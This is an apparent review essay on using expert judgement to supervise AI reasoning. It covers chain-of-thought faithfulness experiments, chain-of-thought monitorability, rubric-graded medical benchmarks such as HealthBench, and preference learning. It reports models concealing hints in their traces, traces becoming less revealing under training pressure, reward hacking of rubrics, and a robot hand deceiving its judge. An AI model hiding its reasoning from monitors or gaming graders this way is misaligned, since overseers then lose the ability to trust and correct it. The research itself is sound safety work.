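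A trainer cannot yet use Anthropic's method to check long traces. The method captures only part of what the model computes, and a person needs a few hours to make sense of the results for a prompt of a few dozen words.

### Hints that models used without mentioning

Most tests of faithfulness change the question rather than the model's internals. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions with a bias built in. In one version, the worked examples before the question all had A as the right answer. The models often followed the pattern, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

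One question asked whether "Wayne Rooney shot from outside the eighteen" was a plausible sentence about sport. Without the bias, the model explained that Rooney is a footballer and that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. With the bias, it wrote that the phrase was not common in football and probably referred to American football or golf, and concluded that the sentence was implausible. Anyone who follows football could have marked that step wrong. An expert can therefore catch some unfaithful reasoning without knowing that it is unfaithful, because a model arguing for a wrong answer must make a mistake somewhere. If the bias had pointed to the right answer, the expert might have found no error.

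In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on two newer models trained to reason at length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1. They put each question to the model twice, with and without a hint. Some hints were harmless, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. Others were improper, such as an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. If the model changed its answer to match the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Because answers also vary by chance, they used switches to answers the hint had not suggested to estimate how many of the changes were accidental, and adjusted for this.

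| Model | Mentioned the hint (all hints) | Mentioned the hint (improper hints) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 20% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39% | 29% |

Traces that failed to mention the hint were longer on average, so the models were not leaving it out to save space. Both models mentioned hints less often on a harder set of questions. Training Claude with rewards for right answers made its traces more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28% on the easier set and 20% on the harder one.

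### When a task needs written working

These rates are weak evidence about tasks that a model can do only by writing out its working. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is C" without any working, so it is unsurprising that the trace leaves the hint out. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that researchers should distinguish traces that justify an answer from traces that compute it. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) draws a related distinction between models that need written reasoning to solve a task and models that merely tend to write it. It is safer to rely on the need, because later training can change the tendency.

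METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this in 2025 by adapting Chen and colleagues' design. It made the hints harder to use, so that a model had to do a substantial calculation to get the answer from them, and the traces nearly always showed that calculation. METR also found that a reader could often tell from the trace that a model had used a hint, even when the model never acknowledged it. Dhoot replicated Emmons and colleagues' work on 11 models from six families and again found that unfaithful traces occurred mostly on easy tasks.

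An earlier test supports the same conclusion. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut traces short and made the model answer from what was left. This rarely changed the answer on easy science questions, so the model had not needed the missing text, but it changed the answer more than half the time on algebra word problems.

An incomplete trace can also be useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, reports that reading models' traces can be far more effective for catching misbehaviour than watching only their actions and outputs. According to *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind it, longer traces are usually more informative, and leading models' traces were generally good enough for catching misbehaviour, though not perfect.

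That is reassuring for monitoring, but less so for process supervision. A monitor looking for misconduct needs only one revealing remark among thousands of words, whereas a trainer who scores every step assumes that each one contributed to the answer roughly as it appears to. Suppose a model recognises a disease at once from the pattern of symptoms and then writes six steps of textbook reasoning. A physician may approve all six, and training will then make the model more likely to write such steps, while also reinforcing whatever unseen process preceded them.

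### Training on the wrong working

If a model's answers depend on the content of its written steps, training it on wrong steps should make its answers worse. Kaya Stechly, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues tested this in 2025 with small models trained from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces recorded the moves of A*, a standard search procedure that keeps a list of places it could explore next and always picks the most promising one. A computer can check every line of such a trace.

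Even models trained only on correct traces often wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct path. The researchers then paired each maze with the trace from a different maze, so the steps had nothing to do with the problem. Models trained on these mismatched traces found about as many correct paths as those trained on correct traces, and did better on some unfamiliar types of maze.

Writing before answering may help a model by giving it more computation, whatever it writes. In 2024, Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small models to solve difficult artificial problems after writing a row of dots, which contained no reasoning for anyone to check. The same models failed when they had to answer immediately.

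Large language models may well behave differently, because they have already learned from human writing that one sentence is usually relevant to the next. Dacheng Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on long solutions to mathematics and programming problems. Training on solutions with wrong final answers lowered accuracy by only 3.2% compared with training on correct ones, but shuffling or deleting steps lowered it much more. The model seems to have learned how the steps of a solution fit together, including when to check its work, more than the particular facts in them.

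A trainer cannot infer that a model's steps are sound from the quality of its answers, as DeepMind had already found with grade-school problems. People may also not prefer the steps that teach a model best. In another 2025 study from Kambhampati's group, models learned most from R1's original traces, but 100 participants rated those traces harder to interpret than summaries, explanations written afterwards or traces generated by an algorithm. An expert who rewarded the clearest reasoning would have favoured less effective training material. The expert might still want clear reasoning, for example when the reasoning is the product, as in a mathematical proof or a legal opinion.

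### Why laboratories hesitate to reward traces

Process supervision also conflicts with the use of traces for monitoring. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that training pressure on the content of traces can change what a model writes without changing what it does. The developer then loses a source of warnings about a problem that remains. The researchers recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the traces of their most capable models, even if they dislike what the traces contain.

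In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), whose co-authors included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta, called the chance to read models' reasoning useful but possibly fragile. They asked developers to consider how their decisions might affect it. In April 2026, Guan, Wang and colleagues still described readable traces as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*. A company with that strategy has a strong reason not to reward its models for reasoning that looks good.

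Scoring the steps of a trace is that sort of reward. When an expert marks down a bad step, the model can improve its score by no longer reasoning that way or by no longer writing it down. In difficult mathematics these mostly coincide, because a model that leaves out the working usually can't finish the problem. Where good work depends on recognition, a model can more easily change what it writes without changing how it reasons. If its sound but unexplained judgements lose marks, training will encourage it to add respectable reasons, and a later reader will take those reasons for the cause of the judgement. Physicians on the MYCIN project sometimes had to construct justifications after the fact, and a reward for justification would have produced many more.

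Developers could avoid some of this by leaving the trace alone and labelling steps only in the finished answer. Most reasoning models now write a long private trace and then a shorter solution for the user. An expert could mark that solution like an exam paper, without treating it as a record of how the model thought. This would lose some of the benefits Ought hoped to get from supervising the process, but the expert would at least be judging something they can see.

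However, *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that training on outputs alone can also make traces less revealing, because habits learned in the answer spread to the trace and because the reward for a good-looking answer also reinforces the text that came before it. The paper proposes two remedies that reduce the problem. Even training unrelated to monitoring can make traces less informative. *Controllable Chains of Thought* reports this effect in models given harmless-seeming personas, although nobody had trained them to conceal anything.

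Some researchers want to train traces directly, but for openness instead of for good steps. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) sets three requirements for such training:

1. It should make even the least revealing traces more informative, and not merely raise the average.
2. It should preserve the model's abilities and otherwise change its behaviour little.
3. It should not make the model better at manipulating what it writes.

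The paper builds the first two into the training objective but acknowledges that no objective can guarantee the third. Its method gives the model no feedback from any monitor, which at least avoids teaching it what a particular monitor looks for. An expert's step labels are feedback from a particular judge, so training on them could teach the model what that expert looks for.

Some developers have shaped reasoning traces during training. DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping its trace in one language, accepting slightly lower performance so that people could read the trace.

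### Reasoning with no visible steps

By late 2026, leading models could do much more than earlier ones without writing out any reasoning. On 2 December, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). It describes a test in which models had to solve mathematics problems with no written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that earlier models could solve would take about 6.

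Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people oversee models are weakening, some faster than they expected. This also weakens METR's reply to the hint experiments, because traces are most trustworthy when a model cannot do the task without them, and each new model may need them for fewer tasks.

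The trend seems to follow from making models better. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, links reasoning without visible steps to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the number of pieces of text, roughly words, and $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that gave each word that came next a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were always choosing among eight equally likely words. Developers try to lower perplexity because lower perplexity goes with better performance on almost everything. Wang and colleagues found that lower perplexity and some changes to a model's internal design also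 improve its ability to reason without written steps. They call this ability an imperfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collected further evidence for the link and called on all the leading laboratories to publish how the two measures are related in their own models. The post also mentions a press report that Astra is a "looped" model, one that runs its internal layers repeatedly before writing each word and so does more work out of sight. OpenAI disputes the reporting, according to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The company agrees that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says this was unintentional. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears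 to think without showing its work*, notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

For a trainer who wants to label steps, missing steps are a simpler problem than unfaithful ones. If a model answers a hard question with two lines of working, an expert can mark only those two lines. The model might have reached its answer by excellent reasoning or by a shortcut that will fail on the next question. Surgeons also leave out steps when they explain their work, but an interviewer can recover many of them with the right questions. When Claude was asked how it had done an addition, however, it described a method it hadn't used.

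The trainer could require the model to write out every step, and the model would probably comply. But where it no longer needs those steps to reach the answer, what it writes may be as unreliable as Claude's explanation that it added numbers by carrying the one.

### When putting it into words makes it worse

Requiring written steps can also harm the work. In 1990, the psychologists Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a 30-second video of a bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some of them spent five minutes describing the robber's face while others did something unrelated. Then everyone tried to pick the robber from eight photographs. Of those who had described the face, 38% succeeded, compared with 64% of the rest. Schooler called the effect "verbal overshadowing".

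Describing a face does make people worse at identifying it later, but the effect is probably smaller than the original experiment found. In 2014, more than twenty laboratories repeated that experiment with the same timing, and describing the face lowered correct identifications by 16 percentage points. When people instead wrote the description straight after the video and waited before seeing the photographs, the drop was only 4 points.

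Expertise may offer some protection against the harm that describing a perception can do to memory. In a 1996 study by Joseph Melcher and Schooler, wine drinkers with no training in tasting became worse at recognising a wine after describing it, but trained tasters did not. A plausible reason is that the untrained drinkers could perceive far more than they had words for, while the trained tasters had the vocabulary to describe what they perceived. If so, asking for reasons will do the most damage in fields where people have learned from experience alone and nobody has developed a shared language for the skill.

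Ryan Liu and colleagues (2024) asked whether models suffer on the same tasks as people. They chose six tasks on which psychologists had found that deliberate thinking or verbalising hurts human performance, and compared models that answered directly with models that reasoned in writing first. On three of the tasks, written reasoning made the models markedly worse:

- **Hidden grammars.** The models saw strings of letters that followed an unstated set of rules and judged whether new strings followed them too. OpenAI's o1-preview, which always reasons before answering, scored 36.3 percentage points below GPT-4o answering directly.
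- **Faces.** The models had to find the person in one photograph among several similar-looking people. All the vision models tested did worse when they reasoned in words.
- **Categories with exceptions.** The models learned to sort vehicles into two groups. One feature predicted the group most of the time but had exceptions, so the reliable method was to remember each vehicle. GPT-4o needed about three passes through the list when it answered directly and more than twelve when it reasoned in writing.

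When GPT-4o had to write out its reasoning, it kept returning to the general rule even after exceptions had shown that the rule failed. De Langhe and colleagues similarly expected people to favour rules when they must justify themselves.

On the other three tasks, written reasoning did not hurt the models as it hurts people. One task overloads human memory with facts about apartments, which a model can reread. Human experience is therefore only a rough guide to where written reasoning will harm a model.

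Later work suggests that written reasoning does harm mainly on a particular kind of task. Zayne Sprague and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred papers in 2024 and found that it helped mainly with mathematics and formal logic, and made little difference elsewhere. In 2025, Tianshi Zheng and colleagues tested 16 models on tasks that required finding a pattern in a handful of examples, and the models consistently did better when they answered directly than when they wrote out their reasoning. The models were bad at stating the pattern, and when they stated it wrongly but still answered correctly, the researchers attributed the correct answer to pattern-finding that never appeared in the text. Newer models may well have overcome some of these difficulties.

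Written reasoning helps most in mathematics and formal logic, where people also find steps easiest to check. Recognizing faces, learning hidden grammars and sorting items into categories with many exceptions are more like chick sexing, where experts struggle to explain their judgments. On such tasks, a trainer who requires written steps may get worse answers and steps that explain little. It would often be better to let the model answer directly and have experts judge the result.

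## Physicians' written criteria for medical answers

Experts can judge a finished answer without relying on the reasoning trace, but training produces far more answers than doctors could read. Laboratories therefore ask experts to write a rubric in advance, which lists what a good answer contains, and a model checks each answer against it. Rubrics make it possible to train on questions with no answer key, but they include only the part of the experts' standard that the experts can state.

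### How HealthBench grades an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, a test of medical advice, in May 2025. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it, and it contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 criteria. Each criterion is worth −10 to +10 points, with negative points for things an answer should avoid. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus" criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, apply to many.

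OpenAI's GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which reused the method to grade Google's AI-written health summaries, applied a median of 12 criteria to each summary and had GPT-4.1 check every one in a separate request. The score is the points earned divided by the positive points available:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

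Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric in the same format that is short enough to score by hand. A model wrote it from a reference answer. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq) for a full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Suppose answer A works through the formula and recommends all 780 mEq, while answer B recommends 150 mEq and explains why but shows no calculation.

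| Criterion (shortened) | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Notes that the acidosis is severe and needs caution | 2 | 2 | 0 |
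| Gives the full amount without mentioning the risk | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Score (out of 22)** | | **12 (0.55)** | **9 (0.41)** |

Answer A scores higher, although it could harm the patient. A strict grader might withhold its three points for showing the steps, because the full wording of that criterion also mentions the reduced dose, and then the two answers would tie. Raising the penalty from −1 to −5 would put answer B ahead, but whoever wrote the rubric would have had to foresee this mistake. *GAPS* (2025) similarly criticises HealthBench because HealthBench's physicians weighted some criteria above others without a transparent rationale.

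Some of these criteria concern reasoning, such as the formula and the steps of the calculation. But the grader checks only whether the reasoning appears in the finished answer, and a model could add it after choosing a dose. Most rubric training is therefore closer to outcome supervision than to process supervision, with the outcome divided into parts. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes exceptions in mathematics, where some rubrics penalise spurious steps that a check of the final answer would miss.

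### How often physicians agree

OpenAI also had physicians mark whether answers met the consensus criteria, to compare their marks with GPT-4.1's. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these marks on 29,511 cases. Two physicians marked most cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases. They marked 77% of the criteria as met, and two people marking at random at that rate would have disagreed about 35% of the time. The physicians did better than chance but still often disagreed about criteria that other physicians had written and agreed on.

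GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. On a measure that weights met and unmet criteria equally, it scored 0.709 against the physicians, who scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the topic.

Differences between individual physicians, such as how strictly they mark, accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in marks. Physicians split on 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer, about the same as the 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. The rate rose to 28.0% when the conversation left out information or was ambiguous. A physician then has to guess at the missing facts before deciding whether an answer is good enough, and two physicians may guess differently. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, reports similar trouble with plausible answers that left emergency thresholds or limits on medication implicit.

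Most of the disagreement remains unexplained, since missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Some of it may arise because individual physicians are inconsistent in their own judgments. No physician marked the same HealthBench case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

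### Scores from 2025 to 2026

In 2025, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0 for GPT-4o and 59.8 for o3, a newer reasoning model. Doctors who wrote answers without help scored lowest in the original tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Doctors could improve answers from September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 the newest models outscored physicians on their own.

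Physicians had thus written a standard that individual physicians did not meet. Similarly, each of the three surgeons mentioned fewer than half of the items that surgeons together could list. The format may also favour models, because a long answer has more chances to meet the many criteria, and a busy doctor may write only what the patient needs.

In 2026 OpenAI released a second test, HealthBench Professional, built on clinicians' own conversations with AI. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 beat doctors who had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that HealthBench evaluations of leading models now also penalise long answers, so recent scores may not be comparable with those from 2025.

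### From test to training reward

Gunjal and colleagues used rubric scores as a training reward. A small Qwen model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them against that question's rubric, and training made the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In one experiment, they compared several sources of reward by training on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and testing on another 1,000.

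| What the grader had | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| No criteria, one overall mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| A reference answer, one overall mark | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' criteria | 34.8% |
| Model-written criteria, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Criteria written by a model that had a good answer to work from worked about as well for training as the physicians' own. This could make tacit knowledge less of an obstacle, because an expert who can answer the question well would not have to explain what makes the answer good. The weak result for overall marks is little evidence about experts' unstated judgement, since a small model gave those marks.

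Other comparisons favour experts more clearly. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) cites a gap of roughly 27 points in accuracy between human-written and model-generated criteria applied by the same grader. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated rubrics for AI agents that use websites and other tools. They gave the generated rubrics 4.1 out of 5 for completeness and the expert-designed ones 4.5. The generated rubrics sometimes missed edge cases, such as a website that limits how often a program may send requests. Someone who has run such programs has probably met this problem, but a writer working from the task description could easily miss it.

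Newer methods look for such gaps by testing a draft rubric on sample answers. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) measures how many answers pass each criterion, then adds criteria for flaws the draft overlooked. Its rubrics' rankings of answers matched those of expert-written rubrics 9% better than the best rival method's did. This comparison treats the experts' list as the target, so it can't show whether the experts left something out.

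### When the score rises and the answers get worse

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, graded the same answers with and without rubrics to find what the rubrics leave out. They trained a model on medical questions with automatically generated rubrics, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they weren't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

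About 90% of the points in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including particular content, and under 9% depended on avoiding faults or on accuracy. HealthBench's physicians had done better, but 76% of their points were still for content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that people find it much easier to list the facts an answer should include than all the ways it might mislead or ramble. Readers can usually recognise a rambling answer, so the missing criteria partly reflect knowledge that people have but can't put into words.

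The grader can also make mistakes. As the grader, GPT-4o-mini often accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the credit it newly awarded early in the model's medical training, and 65% by the end. A better grader kept this between 15% and 21%. The comparison with and without the rubric used that better grader, so its errors cannot be the main reason the judges' verdicts changed.

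*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up the points. In its main experiment, training raised a small model's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on the consensus criteria, which the researchers had kept out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was not to bury the referral in verbose text.

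The researchers then edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases to see how different changes affected the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Shortening the trained model's answers by 42% hardly helped. Grouping the criteria, and giving an answer a group's points only if it met every criterion in that group, helped more. A version that also rewrote the groups raised the consensus score from 26.0 to 36.8. Having the grader read the whole list and give one overall mark worked about as well, at 36.7. Both scores remained far below the untrained model's 54.1, although that model's cautious answers also left out much of what the specific criteria required.

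Grouping the criteria would not by itself fix the bicarbonate rubric. With the dose criteria in one group and the calculation criteria in another, answer A would still win by 13 points to 10. The researchers therefore gave each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. If recommending the full dose cancelled the calculation points, answer B would win.

All of these experiments used small models, and other models judged most of the results. The harm also varies by subject. In creative and other writing, the same additive training improved the answers on held-out criteria. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries a different remedy for reward hacking, which is to drop criteria at random during training.

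### A backflip people could recognise

A doctor who prefers answer B could also simply choose it, without giving a reason or assigning points. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that a system can learn a reward from such choices. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A reward model gives each clip a total score, $R_1$ or $R_2$, and predicts that the person will choose the first clip with probability

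$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Scores of 2 and 1, for example, predict that the person will choose the first clip about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to fit the choices people make. Meanwhile, the robot learns to earn higher scores, which produces new clips to compare.

One simulated robot, little more than a single jointed leg, learned to do backflips from about 900 choices that people made in less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand. The robot trained with it could flip too, but less gracefully, because the reward left out part of what makes a backflip look good. The people choosing were not experts and did not need to be able to do a backflip.

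The method needs enough choices to work, because each one carries little information. *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback* (2019) tested a version with 350 human labels, which managed only one backflip, though the paper was promoting a rival method.

People's choices can convey standards that nobody has put into words, and may convey more than their explanations do, as when Reilly and Doherty's students picked out their own policies. Choices also convey biases. Gunjal and colleagues note that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as an answer's length and formatting. These models are also limited by what the judge can see. In another of OpenAI's early experiments, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

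The learned standard is also hard to inspect. Anyone who reads the bicarbonate rubric can see that the penalty for the full dose is too small, and can change it. A reward model that has learned to prefer long answers has no such line to read, so developers have to discover the preference by testing. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches for writing. It has models continue passages by expert writers, then searches for written criteria that best separate the experts' versions from the models'. This produces a list that people can read, without requiring the experts to explain their writing. Someone still has to check the criteria, because they may pick out superficial differences.

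### Choosing between research proposals

Experts often disagree about whether a research idea is good. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to rate research proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Four researchers scored each of the 135 proposals from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

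Before the discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal out of a pair only 53% of the time, close to chance. Overall agreement was no higher afterwards, at 49%. But when a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion, others who had not taken part agreed 68% of the time, though this figure is based on only 65 comparisons.

To build a test for models, Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher preferred one with strong confidence and by at least two points. They estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of these labels, using scores from people who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller. Agreement was 83% where one other researcher had rated both proposals, but this covered only 50 pairs. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the other models were close to chance.

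Baig and colleagues point out that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance even though they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses can easily score ten points above or below 50%, so small differences between models mean little.

When judging proposals, models gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 agreed with 69% of labels when the two proposals came from different questions. Showing models examples of the researchers' preferences helped only some of them, and their written reasons often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models approved about 65% of the proposals that experts considered unsound, though stricter instructions greatly reduced this share.

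People who share a tacit skill should agree in their judgments even if they cannot explain them. Chick sexers, for example, mostly agree about a bird although they cannot say why. The researchers' low agreement therefore suggests that they do not share such a skill. One researcher may still see what the others miss, but we cannot identify that researcher by measuring how often they agree.

Transcripts of the discussions suggest that much of the disagreement had ordinary causes. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one did not know of relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing. More time would help with these problems. The researchers had 90 minutes for about 15 proposals, and a reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that this was too little time to form a considered opinion.

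Two larger causes would remain. In 23% of cases, the researchers disagreed about what would happen, such as whether a technique would generalise. One of them may have had a better feel for the subject, and running the experiment could show which. In another 21%, they weighted or combined a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently. No experiment on the technique would settle these disagreements, because the researchers lacked a shared standard.

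Experts may agree more when proposals differ more in quality. All the proposals in *TASTE* came from the same model. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI-written proposals with papers that researchers went on to publish, and experts who did not know which was which rated the published work higher, especially on its chance of success. So experts seem to share some standard for research, even if it is too coarse to rank similar proposals.

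A trainer who rewarded a model for matching one researcher's choices could teach it that researcher's guesses and priorities. It would be more informative to carry out both proposals in a sample of pairs and see whose choices turned out well. That would take months but would give the researchers some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for reliable intuition.

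## Rules experts state and rules inferred from their decisions

A rubric contains only what experts can state, while a reward model trained on their choices is hard to inspect. A computer can instead infer explicit rules from experts' decisions. In two experiments 46 years apart, such rules scored higher than rules that experts had stated themselves, but tacit knowledge is only one possible reason.

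### Diagnosing soybean diseases

Michalski and Chilausky published the earlier comparison in 1980, in *Learning by Being Told and Learning from Examples*. It was part of work on PLANT/ds, a University of Illinois expert system that diagnosed 17 common soybean diseases. Michalski, Davis and colleagues described the system in 1983, in *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*. It used 41 descriptors for each plant, such as the month, the rainfall and whether the leaf spots had yellow halos. The researchers chose ones that a grower could check in the field without a microscope.

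PLANT/ds had two sets of rules. For one set, plant pathologists described how they make diagnoses, and the researchers turned their descriptions into weighted rules. The rule for downy mildew has eight significant conditions:

1. The month is July or August. (Other months earn part of the score, such as 0.8 for June.)
2. Rainfall is normal or higher.
3. The damage covers whole fields.
4. The leaves are abnormal.
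5. The leaf spots have no yellow halos.
6. The stem is normal.
7. Mildew grows on the underside of the leaves.
8. If it is September or October, the seeds are abnormal and mouldy.

Two further signs, early leaf fall and malformed leaves, only help to confirm the diagnosis. The program averaged the scores within each group and combined them:

$$E = 0.8\,\bar{s} + 0.2\,\bar{c}$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average for the significant conditions and $\bar{c}$ the average for the confirmatory ones. Suppose a plant seen in August meets every significant condition but one, because the mildew is on the upper side of its leaves, and has one of the two confirmatory signs. Its score for downy mildew is $0.8 \times \tfrac{7}{8} + 0.2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.80$. (The published calculation averages only seven of the eight conditions and gets 0.79.) The same plant scores 0.90 for powdery mildew, which grows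 on the upper side, so the program suggests powdery mildew first and downy mildew as an alternative.

For the other set of rules, a program searched a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed for combinations of descriptors that separated each disease from the rest. One of its rules diagnoses purple seed stain if the plant has eight characteristics, including purple seeds, or if it has normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size and any colour. A pathologist would be unlikely to describe the disease without mentioning purple. Presumably no other disease in the examples produced the second combination, so the program could identify purple seed stain without using the colour.

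The researchers tested both sets on 340 cases.

| Result | Pathologists' stated rules | Rules inferred from cases |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct disease among those suggested | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diseases suggested | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The pathologists' rules nearly always included the right disease among their suggestions but put it first much less often. The pathologists had apparently explained which diseases fitted a plant, but said less about how they chose between them.

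### What the soybean result leaves open

Part of the gap may come from the arithmetic used to combine the pathologists' conditions. The researchers assumed the weights of 0.8 and 0.2 themselves. The pathologists thought that downy mildew was probably not the problem if there was no mildew on the underside of the leaves, yet the formula gave such a plant a score of 0.80 for downy mildew. The researchers tried a stricter method, scoring a group of conditions by the weakest one, but averaging worked better. The 71.8% therefore reflects both what the pathologists said and how well the researchers combined it.

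PLANT/ds also scored diseases differently under the two sets of rules. It suggested a disease only if the score reached 0.65 under the stated rules or 0.80 under the inferred ones, and it combined alternative descriptions of the same disease differently. The researchers chose these settings by experiment to suit each set. That is a reasonable way to show each at its best, but it means the comparison was between scoring methods as well as rules.

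Marion Edwards, whose 1991 notes appear in Bloedorn (1992), *Soybean data explanation*, later compared the published rules for the disease phyllosticta leaf spot and found that they contradicted each other. The pathologists' rule required normal or higher rainfall, while the inferred rule required normal or lower rainfall. Edwards had two versions of the data, neither of them the original. The affected plants had grown in normal or dry conditions in one version and in normal or wet conditions in the other, and she could not determine which was right. She also tried to reproduce the results for the pathologists' rules by hand and failed, possibly because her data differed.

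Edwards found another likely error in the data. In the public version, 144 plants were recorded as having normal stems but also as having fallen over, which the researchers counted as a stem abnormality. She concluded that somebody had probably swapped the codes for "yes" and "no". A program that inferred rules from this version would have treated the error as a fact about soybeans, whereas a pathologist would have noticed the contradiction.

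### Matching medical specialists

By 1986, the same line of research had extended to medicine. In *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues inferred rules for three tasks at a cancer institute in Ljubljana, using 70% of the records for each task and testing the rules on the other 30%. They repeated this four times with different random splits. The ranges below cover three versions of the rules, from the full set to a drastically shortened one.

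| Task | Patients | Inferred rules correct | Specialists correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting whether breast cancer will return | 286 | 60–68% | 64% |
| Locating the original tumour | 339 | 29–41% | 42% |
| Diagnosis from images of the lymph system | 148 | 80–82% | 85% (an estimate) |

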